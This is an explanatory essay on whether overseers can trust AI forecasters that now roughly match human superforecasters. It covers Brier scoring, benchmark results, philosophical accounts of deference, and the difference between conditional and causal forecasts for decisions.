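# Which human epistemic skills overseers must retain once AI forecasts outperform them

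## AI forecasts, how they are scored, and how they compare with people

An AI forecaster is a computer system that gives probabilities for future events, such as the result of an election, the outbreak of a war or the level of an interest rate. Most are large language models with search tools and a fixed research procedure. Forecasting as a discipline goes back to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts and found that most did hardly better than chance. He later described "superforecasters", a small group of people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. As of late 2026, the best AI forecasters score about as well as superforecasters. The overseer is the person who must still decide whether and how to use each forecast, and answer for the result.

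In July 2026, some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and the blogger Scott Alexander wanted to know its chances. He asked an AI forecaster built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced a forecast of 7%, with 212 sources. The reasons given were that over 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine work had failed, the project's timetable left little room for delay, few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and the United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving would be hard to show. Alexander then tried a rival system from the company Preseen, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who said 5 to 10% depending on how one read the wording. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters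 Are Here* describes the episode.

A donor given that 7% cannot wait until 2040 to check it, but can ask how the system reached it and how well such systems have done on questions whose answers are now known.

### From question to probability

Forecasting starts with a question precise enough that two strangers would agree on the answer once the outcome is known. "Will colds become rarer?" is too vague. "Will the rate of colds halve by 2040?" is more precise, but it leaves open whether to count colds or the people who catch them.

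A program called a scaffold then directs the language model's research. Cassi AI has built one of the strongest systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes its stages. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and discards anything outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. FutureSearch's system worked similarly on the colds question. Within two minutes it had launched three subagents (helper processes with narrower tasks) and was researching whether households would adopt a new standard of air cleaning.

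Pooling matters because the same model can give different answers to the same question. In a hypothetical set of five runs that return 4, 6, 7, 9 and 20%, the outlier pulls the mean up to 9.2% but hardly affects the median, which is 7%. According to *FutureEval*, Metaculus' account of its forecasting tournaments for AI systems, most winning systems pool several forecasts in a similar way. They also correct the result for past over- or underconfidence and keep it between a minimum and a maximum, so that it never reaches 0 or 100%. Winners used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the other systems. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth around nine months of progress in the underlying models, but only when the underlying model is already among the best.

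AI forecasters' big advantage over people is how quickly they can do research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a skilled forecaster a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, so the estimate calls for some caution, but the essay gives concrete examples. For one tournament question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Because searching takes so little time, the system can use a base rate (how often similar events have happened before) at nearly every step, where a person short of time would rely on intuition. De Neufville also notes that these systems cannot handle some web pages, sometimes misapply the rules of probability, and can be overconfident in their own reasoning.

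### Scoring a probability

Getting 85% of questions right is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the questions may have been easy. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) across all resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome is known. Lower scores are better. The table uses invented numbers to compare an AI forecaster with a rival who says 40% every time.

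| Event | AI's forecast | Outcome | AI's squared gap | Squared gap for "always 40%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| B | 70% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| C | 40% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| D | 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| E | 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.062** | **0.240** |

The score depends on two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that go on to happen. The rival in the table gave every event 40%, and two in five happened, so its calibration is perfect, but its forecasts are useless for telling one event from another. Calibration is easier to fix because a system's builder can adjust its forecasts with a formula, for example by shifting 80% forecasts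 upwards if they come true 90% of the time. A formula can't add discrimination, because that requires information about the particular case.

Squaring the gap also rewards honesty. Suppose the best probability anyone could give, on all the information to be had, is *p*, and the forecaster states *q*. The expected Brier score is then

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so shading a forecast up or down never improves the average score. The second term is due to chance, and no skill can remove it. Saying 90% when 70% is right gives an average score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as saying 50%.

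One outcome cannot prove a 90% forecast wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a miss one time in ten. Each miss brings a large penalty, a squared gap of 0.81, and is some evidence against the forecaster. Suppose one system's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time and another's come true only 70% of the time. A single miss is three times as likely from the worse system (30% against 10%), but an overseer who began with good grounds for trust should keep most of it. Six misses in twenty independent forecasts would be about 22 times as likely from the worse system.

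Real contests are often closer than that. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by the forecasting company Good Judgment, compares its superforecasters' forecasts for 16 US Senate races in November 2026 with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat would win Alaska, which was still too close to call. If the Republican won there, the scores would rise to 0.108 and 0.130. The result of one race could therefore change either score by more than the 0.015 gap between them.

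### Where the comparison stands in late 2026

Three ongoing contests compare AI forecasters with skilled people. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, uses questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so no model can have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. Some are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest are "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model as late as October 2025.

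By July 2026 the institute judged that parity was likely. It could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the highest-ranked, the one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear in about four in ten samples. Cassi's system was also the first AI whose maker the leaderboard names to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. That result matters more than the one on dataset questions, where quick access to long data series gives machines an advantage.

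The best specialised AI systems now score almost the same as superforecasters on ForecastBench. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which constant 50% guesses score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the autumn scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not would score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. Harford describes a score at this level as far better than guessing and far worse than omniscience.

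The human side of the comparison is its weak point. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so it adjusts for difficulty with a statistical extrapolation that, by its own account, grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the baseline dates from July 2024 and comes from individuals who worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. It adds that many of the questions are not ones decision-makers would ask, and that some systems may be relying on market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison, but its complaint about the date is sound, and the institute concedes it. A new round with superforecasters would update the baseline, and the institute planned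 one for autumn 2026. In October Harford reported that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and no results had appeared by early December.

Good Judgment also cited the Metaculus tournaments, where professional forecasters had led AI systems "by a large margin". That was true until 2025. In these tournaments, now called FutureEval, ten professionals and the ten best AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. The margins below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

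| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions a point is a hundredth of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what actually happened. A lead of 20 points is like giving the true outcome 61% where the bots gave it 50%. A lead of 0.26 is like giving it 50.13%. The summer p-value was 0.935, so a gap of this size or larger is what one would nearly always see between two equal teams. As individuals the professionals did better than that suggests: four of the ten beat every single bot. (The size of the bot team matters as well, since a pool of all 274 bots came out 12 points behind.)

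The third contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. In July Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup, and one then became the first AI to win, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). By the reasoning above, this does not show that 15% was a bad forecast. The win is also weak evidence of skill, because luck plays a large part with so few questions. Halfway through the summer cup, only two of the spring's human top ten were in the top ten again. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches.

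The evidence supports rough parity between AI and human forecasters, and does not yet show that AI is ahead. If AI does move ahead, "outperform" will mean only that it has a better average score on the kinds of question that get scored. Human forecasters could still be closer on many individual questions. The scored questions also mostly resolve within months and have a clear answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on these, but leaves open whether it would do as well on questions about what would happen if a government changed a policy, or about the progress of AI itself. The 7% forecast for colds by 2040 is also quite unlike any forecast scored so far.

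### How far ahead could AI get?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error" and that trained people are already close to that limit. If so, most of what remains in these people's scores is the *p*(1 − *p*) term in the formula above. Chess was quite different, because human limitations left machines plenty of room to do better.

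Daniel Reeves makes a similar argument from data. A 2010 study he co-wrote compared prediction markets with simple statistical models and found that the markets reduced the error by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. If all the human effort behind the markets improves forecasts so little, there may be little room for further improvement.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* takes the other side, with about 70% confidence. Alexander mainly replies that sport is a bad guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close, which pushes *p* towards one half, where chance matters most. Markets beat constant 50% guesses by about 0.04 in Brier score on the sports data, while professionals beat such guesses by about 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics. So people have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as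 the sports result, taken literally, would allow.

This reply shows that the ceiling on sports forecasting does not carry over to geopolitics, but Alexander has only analogies for estimating where the geopolitical ceiling is. Consider an event that is going to happen and that a market of skilled people puts at 50%. If the best possible AI improved on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would on average give the event 54%. The figure would be 56% if the gain matched the one an elite forecasting team claims over ordinary superforecasters, and 62% if it matched the gain of chess programs over grandmasters. Alexander calls this arithmetic napkin work, and it deserves no more weight than that. Still, it suggests that the two camps disagree less than their slogans imply. A gain of 4 points could be consistent with the near-draw that Kapoor and Narayanan predict,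 though 12 points would be hard to reconcile with their view.

The test is whether AI scores flatten once they reach the professionals' level. Alexander expected a good indication by July 2027 and a decisive one by July 2028. The only evidence so far is from FutureEval, where AI went from 1.25 points behind the professionals in spring to 0.26 behind in summer. Wilson finds this change far too small to distinguish from noise (p = 0.784).

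## When to adopt a better forecaster's probability as one's own

Suppose an AI forecaster has scored better than an overseer on several hundred resolved questions, and on a new question it gives 70% where the overseer would have said 50%. The overseer could keep the 50%, settle somewhere in between, or adopt the 70%. Adopting it is called deference, and philosophers have a precise rule for it:

P(*A* | the expert's probability for *A* is *x*) = *x*.

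The left side is the overseer's own probability for an event *A*, given that the expert's probability is *x*. An overseer who follows the rule and learns that the AI gives *A* a probability of 70% will adopt 70% too. In 1988 the philosopher Haim Gaifman used the rule to define an expert. Someone is an expert for you if your probabilities obey the rule, but this definition doesn't settle whom you should treat as one.

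### What the expert has to know

Accepting the rule for a forecaster means expecting good calibration, but the forecaster must also have taken account of whatever the overseer knows. Someone who knew nothing about the events in question could sensibly adopt the forecasts of the well-calibrated rival who always said 40%, but someone who knew that one of the events was nearly certain could not.

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two ways of being an expert. A "database expert" knows everything you know and more, so you can adopt its probability as it stands. An "analyst expert" is better than you at weighing evidence but may have less of it, so you should adopt the probability it would give after seeing your evidence. AI forecasters are a mixture of the two, because they read far more than any overseer could but cannot search the overseer's email.

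An AI forecaster gives a hypothetical merger a 70% chance of closing by its due date of 31 March. The overseer, who works on the deal, then receives a confidential letter in which the regulator asks for more documents. If, among otherwise similar mergers, such letters arrive in 10% of those that close on time and 60% of those that do not, the letter is six times as likely when the merger will be late. The odds of closing on time therefore fall from 7:3 to 7:18, which is a probability of 28%.

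The rule fails even if 70% was the best forecast anyone could make without the letter, because the overseer has to take both the forecast and the letter into account. If the overseer is free to show the AI the letter, the simplest fix is to rerun the forecast with it. Otherwise the overseer has to adjust the forecast alone, which is easy to get wrong. The arithmetic is easy, but it may be hard to find out what the AI already knew. If the AI had already read a leaked report of the letter, the right answer would still be 70%, and moving to 28% would count the same bad news twice.

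### Trusting a forecaster without copying its number

The rule has a second weakness when an expert is unsure whether its own probabilities are the right ones. Adam Elga calls such experts "modest". Suppose ambiguous evidence supports a confidence of either 70% or 40% in some claim, and an expert settles on 70% but is only 70% sure that this is the right level. An overseer who supposes that 70% is right is then certain of something the expert doubts, so the two cannot agree on everything. Hall, Elga and others therefore proposed adopting the probabilities the expert would have after learning that its own probabilities were the right ones.

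*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this repair is too weak. In its example, an expert gives 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true and 80% to the false one. An overseer who starts at 50–50 satisfies the repaired rule, because anyone who learned which probabilities were the expert's could work out which possibility is true. Yet an overseer who used the expert's actual probabilities to choose sides in even bets would lose every time.

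"Deference Done Better" proposes that you defer to an expert if you would rather make any decision with the expert's probabilities than with your own, and compares this to granting power of attorney. The paper proves that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A better Brier score is evidence that a forecaster meets this standard, but does not guarantee it. For example, forecasting 3% when the right probability is 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, but a town might evacuate at 3% and not at 1%.

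On this account, an overseer can trust a forecaster without believing its exact number. *Local Trust*, an online essay on the same theory, describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75% but should still be given the decision, whatever the payoffs. Suppose a system forecasts 10%, 75% or 95%, each equally often, and the events happen 5%, 70% and 100% of the time, respectively. An overseer who cannot tell the events apart would give each a 58% chance. Letting the system's forecasts decide does at least as well on average as relying on the 58%, whatever chance of success is needed to make acting worthwhile. An overseer who has studied the system's record can do better still by reading 75% as 70%, which changes the decision if, for example, acting is worthwhile only above 72%.

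This kind of trust can also be limited to a particular subject. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster whom you would trust about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to the overseer's own reasons for saying 50%. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace them. Her main argument, which goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that if someone has a track record of being more accurate than you, mixing your own view into theirs will tend to make the result worse. Jennifer Lackey holds that the authority's belief is one more piece of evidence, however weighty. She objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons have little left to help them notice when an authority has gone badly wrong.

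To test both views, suppose the AI typically misses the best possible probability by 10 percentage points and the overseer by 20. Neither is consistently too high or too low, and their errors are independent. The table shows the amount that error adds to the expected Brier score when the overseer mixes the two estimates.

| Weight on the overseer's own estimate | Added to the Brier score |
|---|---|
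| 0% (full deference) | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0080 |
| 40% | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0125 |
| 100% | 0.0400 |

Lackey is right that the weaker forecaster has something to contribute, but the benefit is small and disappears once the weight on the overseer's estimate reaches 40%. An overseer who would average the two forecasts equally would do better to adopt the AI's probability outright, as Zagzebski recommends. So would an overseer who reads the same news as the AI and makes many of the same mistakes, because the best weight on the overseer's estimate is zero if the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5.

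A fact the AI lacks can improve a forecast much more than a second opinion can. In the merger example, moving from 70% to 28% improves the expected Brier score by 0.176. If only one question in a hundred offered such a correction, the average gain would be about 0.0018 per question. That is nearly as much as the 0.002 gain shown in the table for giving the overseer's private estimate the ideal weight on all hundred questions. With numbers like these, an overseer short of time should look for facts the AI lacks before refining a rival forecast.

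Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI and sides with Lackey. Lange's worry is that users will see an AI's good record and assume it has already considered their reasons. In the merger example, that would mean leaving the forecast at 70% because the AI "must have known" about the letter. Lange's actual rule, however, is to defer by default and to hold back in four situations:

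- the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In ordinary cases this gives the same answer as Zagzebski's view, but it also requires the overseer to stay able to recognise the exceptions.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

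Some philosophers doubt that an AI can be an authority, because an authority is usually defined as someone who knows or understands more than the layperson, and language models may have no beliefs. Hauswald (2025) proposes changing the definition. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth, which is reasonable if they are reliable enough. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that language models produce "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech made without regard for truth, and that they cannot take responsibility for it.

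Hauswald, in the title of a reply in Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asks why there should not be reliable "bullshit machines". This is a good question for forecasting, since a system can earn a good Brier score without any regard for truth. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition of authority would also make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. That may be a fault in the definition, but someone who wants to know the tree's age can still rely on its rings.

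Mizrahi's point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's outputs can justify belief or action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong for beliefs, since a thermometer can justify believing that it is cold. It is more plausible for decisions that affect other people. If a government evacuates a town on an AI's forecast, the residents can reasonably expect an official to explain why relying on it was sensible, and that official needs to know enough to do so.

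### Choosing between experts

Even someone who accepts Zagzebski's view first has to identify the authority. In 2001 Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the layperson could use. Bell argues that such evidence also applies to AI because it bears on whether a source is likely to be right, and a source does not need beliefs or intentions to be likely to be right.

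| Kind of evidence | What to look for in AI forecasters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | Whether one system's reasons answer the other's | A weak case can be fluently written |
| Agreement of others | What other people and systems forecast | They may rely on the same sources |
| Appraisal by others | Results from independent evaluators | The evaluators may have used easier or different questions |
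| Interests | Who built or paid for the system, and what they gain from the answer | Someone with a stake can still be right |
| Track record | Scores on the same resolved questions | The record may not cover questions like this one |

Arguments are the evidence laypeople most want to rely on, and often the hardest for them to use. Someone who cannot judge an argument directly can still see which expert answers objections and which avoids them. This is weaker evidence with language models, because they can write a plausible answer to almost any objection.

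Goldman thought track records might be the layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. In one of his examples, most people cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. This method suits forecasting unusually well because every resolved question provides such a test.

The 7% forecast about colds lacks the best kind of evidence, a long record of resolved AI forecasts made fourteen years ahead. A rival AI and a superforecaster roughly agreed with it, but all three could have drawn on the same history of failed vaccines. A donor would therefore have to rely more on the arguments, and judging those takes some knowledge of viruses, vaccines and how people behave.

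### Three answers to what people should keep

Perhaps overseers should keep the skill of forecasting itself. In the merger example, the overseer had to estimate how often a regulator's letter precedes a delay, a small forecast that no study of the AI's record would supply. Lange also warns that specialists who always defer may come to relay the machine's decisions passively and lose the ability to challenge them. People who still forecast can also provide the up-to-date human baseline that ForecastBench has lacked.

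The drawback is that an overseer who handles twenty forecasts a month does not have time to repeat the AI's research for each one, and would usually produce a less accurate probability by trying. A few professional forecasters could maintain a human baseline, so not every overseer would need to become one.

A less demanding option is for overseers to keep only the skills of evaluating forecasters, much as patients choose surgeons without being able to operate. Comparing Brier scores takes arithmetic and a list of outcomes, and persuasive writing cannot change the result. The same methods work for elections, epidemics and interest rates, so one overseer can compare systems in many fields. This is the best default where there is a long record of similar questions. It works much less well for the colds forecast, which has no such record, and it would not have helped the overseer interpret the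 regulator's letter.

The third answer is to have other AIs do the checking. Few donors would read all the sources behind the colds forecast, but a second AI could do so in minutes and repeat the check every day. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) acknowledges the attraction of a machine overseer that does not get tired, distracted or overloaded. If AI becomes better than people at forecasting, it may well become better at finding mistakes in forecasts too.

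Wood and Rebera reply that people can respond to situations in ways that no one can write down as rules. If someone could, they argue, engineers would probably have built those abilities into the machine already. This argument is weak against language models, which learn from examples and don't need written rules. Forecasting wars and elections also seemed to require unwritten judgment until machines began to do it well. Their military example is more convincing because it concerns what people ought to do. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss a reason not to attack. Similarly, an accurate forecast that a merger has a 28% chance of closing on time does not settle whether to delay a factory opening.

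A more serious difficulty is that the checking AI also needs checking. It may share the forecaster's blind spots, especially if both use the same underlying model. A third AI would need checking too. At some point a person has to compare the result with something independent of the AIs, such as an outcome, an original document or a sum worked by hand. AI can still do most of the checking, provided someone can tell whether its checks work.

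### Four tests for a skill

It makes more sense to decide skill by skill than to apply any one of these answers to all of an overseer's work, which includes both adding up scores and noticing that a letter matters. People need to keep a skill if the forecaster's average accuracy doesn't remove the need for it, no other tool can meet that need without needing the same check, people are good enough at it to help, and rebuilding it would take too long.

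When a forecaster has a good record on elections, it is less useful for the overseer to re-estimate the odds of an ordinary election. But the overseer can't tell from that record whether they asked the question the decision depends on, or whether this forecast is missing a crucial fact.

*Can another tool meet the need without needing the same check?* A spreadsheet can calculate Brier scores, and a person can confirm that it works by doing a few rows by hand. But a second AI that searches for missing facts may overlook the same fact as the first, and only someone able to notice the gap unaided would catch that.

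Overseers may be bad at checking forecasts even when a check is needed. If their changes make forecasts less accurate on average, training them to keep making such changes would do harm. It would be better to rely less on the forecast, for example by choosing a plan that still works if the forecast is wrong.

One reason to retain a skill is that it would take too long to rebuild. Most people could learn to calculate a Brier score in an afternoon, so an organisation can safely let that skill lapse. But it may take years of working on mergers to learn which of a regulator's letters signal real trouble, and an overseer who needs that knowledge may have only a morning to use it.

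## Asking the question the decision depends on

A widely used healthcare algorithm scored patients by how much their care was likely to cost, as a proxy for how much care they needed. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Because spending reflected need differently in the two groups, predicting spending more accurately would not have fixed the problem. Zhang and Coston (2026) use this case in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* to show that a model can predict accurately and still estimate the wrong quantity for its purpose.

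An overseer can make the same mistake in a one-sentence question to an AI forecaster. A Brier score will not show the mistake, because it only measures how close the forecast was to the outcome of the question as written.

### Writing the question

The first step is to name the decision. For example, the donor interested in ending the common cold might have to choose between giving $1 million to the project and giving it to something else. The next step is to list the outcomes that would change that choice. Would the donor still give if colds fell by a quarter, or if they halved only in rich countries? An outcome doesn't need to be forecast if the donor would make the same choice either way.

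The question then needs a date, a threshold and a source that will settle it. "Will the rate of colds halve by 2040?" has a date and a threshold but no source, and it leaves open whether to count colds or the people who catch them.

The difference is large. Suppose people catch three colds a year on average and colds strike at random. About 95% of people then catch at least one. If the total number of colds halves, 78% of people still catch at least one, a fall of less than a fifth. To halve the number of people who catch a cold, the total would have to fall by nearly 80%.

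Finding a source is harder, since the United States doesn't routinely count colds. The donor could name a household survey, but would also have to choose a baseline year, because pandemic behaviour distorted the figures from 2020 onwards. Without a good survey, the forecast combines the chance that colds become rarer with the chance that anyone can prove it. If colds had a 12% chance of halving and there were a 50% chance of measuring this properly, the forecast for a verified halving would be 6%, though the donor probably cares more about the 12%.

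The last step is to check that the question still captures what matters, because wording can drift. Alexander asked about colds but gives the AI's answer as the chance of US respiratory infections halving, and those include flu. A useful test is to imagine ways the donor could be disappointed by a "yes" or delighted by a "no". If colds fell by 45%, the answer would be "no", but the project would have been a great success. Asking about several thresholds fixes this, and FutureSearch's system suggested trying a 25% reduction by 2035. Changing the threshold wouldn't help if colds halved because of an unrelated company's vaccine, since the answer would be "yes" even though the donor's money had achieved nothing.

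### Three questions that look alike

De Neufville argues that decision-makers struggle to use a single probability because they also need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely. This takes more than one kind of question. For an action *A* and an outcome *B*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, distinguish three:

- P(*B*) is the chance that *B* happens.
- P(*B* | *A*) is the chance that *B* happens, given that *A* does. This is a conditional forecast.
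- P(*B* | do(*A*)) is the chance that *B* happens if someone steps in and makes *A* happen. This is a causal forecast.

A conditional forecast differs from a causal one when something else makes both *A* and *B* more likely. Suppose a health ministry is worried about hospitals running out of beds and is deciding whether to run a handwashing campaign. In this invented example, the campaign has no effect, but ministries usually run it in severe flu winters, which is also when beds run out. The table covers 1,000 winters.

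| Type of winter | With campaign | Beds run out | Without campaign | Beds run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flu | 180 | 108 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild flu | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 36 (5%) |
| **All** | **260** | **112 (43%)** | **740** | **48 (6.5%)** |

A perfect conditional forecaster would give a 43% chance of a bed shortage with the campaign and 6.5% without it. A minister who took the gap for the campaign's effect would think the campaign made shortages more than six times as likely. The causal answer comes from comparing winters of the same severity, and there the campaign makes no difference. One winter in five is severe, and the chance of a shortage is 60% in a severe winter and 5% in a mild one, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16% whether or not the ministry runs the campaign.

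FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, how likely AI was to cause a disaster with more than $1 billion in damages. The model's forecast was about 62% if US legislators paused the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and about 8% if they did not. It gave the pause a 1.5% chance of passing. Its reasoning was that only a great shock could push the pause through and that such a shock would probably come with large damages, not that the pause itself would be dangerous. This is quite reasonable as a conditional forecast, but it would badly mislead a policymaker deciding whether to back the pause.

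The same confusion can reverse a ranking. In a footnote, Astral Codex Ten imagines Democrats asking an AI which presidential candidate to nominate. The AI might predict that they would nominate Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, mainly in an economic crisis, when voters would be blaming the Republicans anyway. It could then give her a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Gavin Newsom 50%, even if Newsom would do better than her in any given circumstances.

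An overseer can catch this by reading the forecaster's reasons and checking whether they concern the effects of *A* or how *A* would come about. Opus 5's reasons were about how a pause would come about. Sometimes the overseer can then remove the problem by adding a fact to the question. If a minister already knows that this winter is mild and includes that, both forecasts become 5%.

When there are many common causes, an AI could forecast every combination of them. Alexander attributes this suggestion to forecasting experts and notes that ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 combinations, which is absurd for people but feasible for AI. It works only if the list of variables includes every important common cause and leaves out anything that *A* itself changes. For example, comparing only winters with equal handwashing would hide any good the campaign did. So someone has to understand roughly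 how the causes are related before the forecasts can help. Alexander knew of at least one company trying something like this, but of no studies of how well it works.

### How well AI answers "what if"

AI roughly matches superforecasters on ordinary questions, but it did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it around late 2025. According to Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute, the models did not seem to fully grasp the concept. In November 2026, the experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at this than top superforecasters. They would not guess how it compared with the average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should allow a better comparison within months.

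Causal forecasts are harder to score because only one of the alternatives ever happens. The institute's researchers address this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight. They can save a game, change one thing, play on and compare the results. Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic and, separately, gave it 500 gold. All nine models in their main comparison forecast the altered games better on average when the prompt mentioned the change, though the gains were small (between 0.013 and 0.062). In a side test, mentioning the new republic worsened another model's Brier score from 0.169 to 0.360; always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. The researchers call these pilots demonstrations, and the pilots are too small to support firm conclusions.

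*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in the same game, with eleven language models. The test included placebo edits, which change nothing relevant. In the main setting, ten of the eleven models beat chance at predicting whether an edit would push a quantity up or down, but the models were much worse at predicting the size of the change. All eleven would have scored better by assuming that no edit had any effect, and they moved their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to skill at predicting the effects of edits, since GLM-5.3, the model that best predicted the game's quantities, came eighth at predicting the direction of an effect.

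A game is much simpler than an economy, and these were general language models without a commercial forecasting scaffold. Newer models may do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol did beat the assumption of no effect when given a manual on the game and extra tools. For now, it seems wise to trust AI forecasts of an effect's direction more than forecasts of its size. Overseers can also use a placebo, such as changing the campaign's logo. If that changes the forecast of bed shortages as much as running the campaign does, neither change in the forecast is meaningful.

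Companies already sell forecasts of this kind. In FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the company describes a tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition, and tells users to switch to another tool if the condition is their own choice. The second tool takes a list of options, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000, and asks the AI to imagine that it is in the room advising the person who will decide. It also tells the AI to count other people's reactions to the decision. (A published forecast can provoke reactions too.)

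FutureSearch restricts this tool to cases where a specific person is deciding, provides the relevant context, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. These conditions give the AI less reason to guess what circumstances would lead to the decision. The donor to the colds project could meet all four. But FutureSearch's evidence that the tool works about as well as a great human adviser is its own reading of the AI's reasoning, and the track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster, not the tool. A funder could test the tool better by choosing at random among equally promising applications and comparing the forecasts with the outcomes of both the funded and unfunded projects.

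### Who should write the question

*$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Good Judgment asked four leading chatbots in late 2025 to write questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT kept proposing questions about United Nations action, which Russia can usually veto. Gemini's questions presupposed that exact casualty figures would be available. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure them, and Grok often wrote questions that nobody could settle until long after the fighting had ended.

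Adler writes forecasting questions for a living and so has a commercial interest in this verdict. The article also gives no count of the bad questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* repeated the criticism in 2026 and added that no benchmark measures the work of deciding what to ask.

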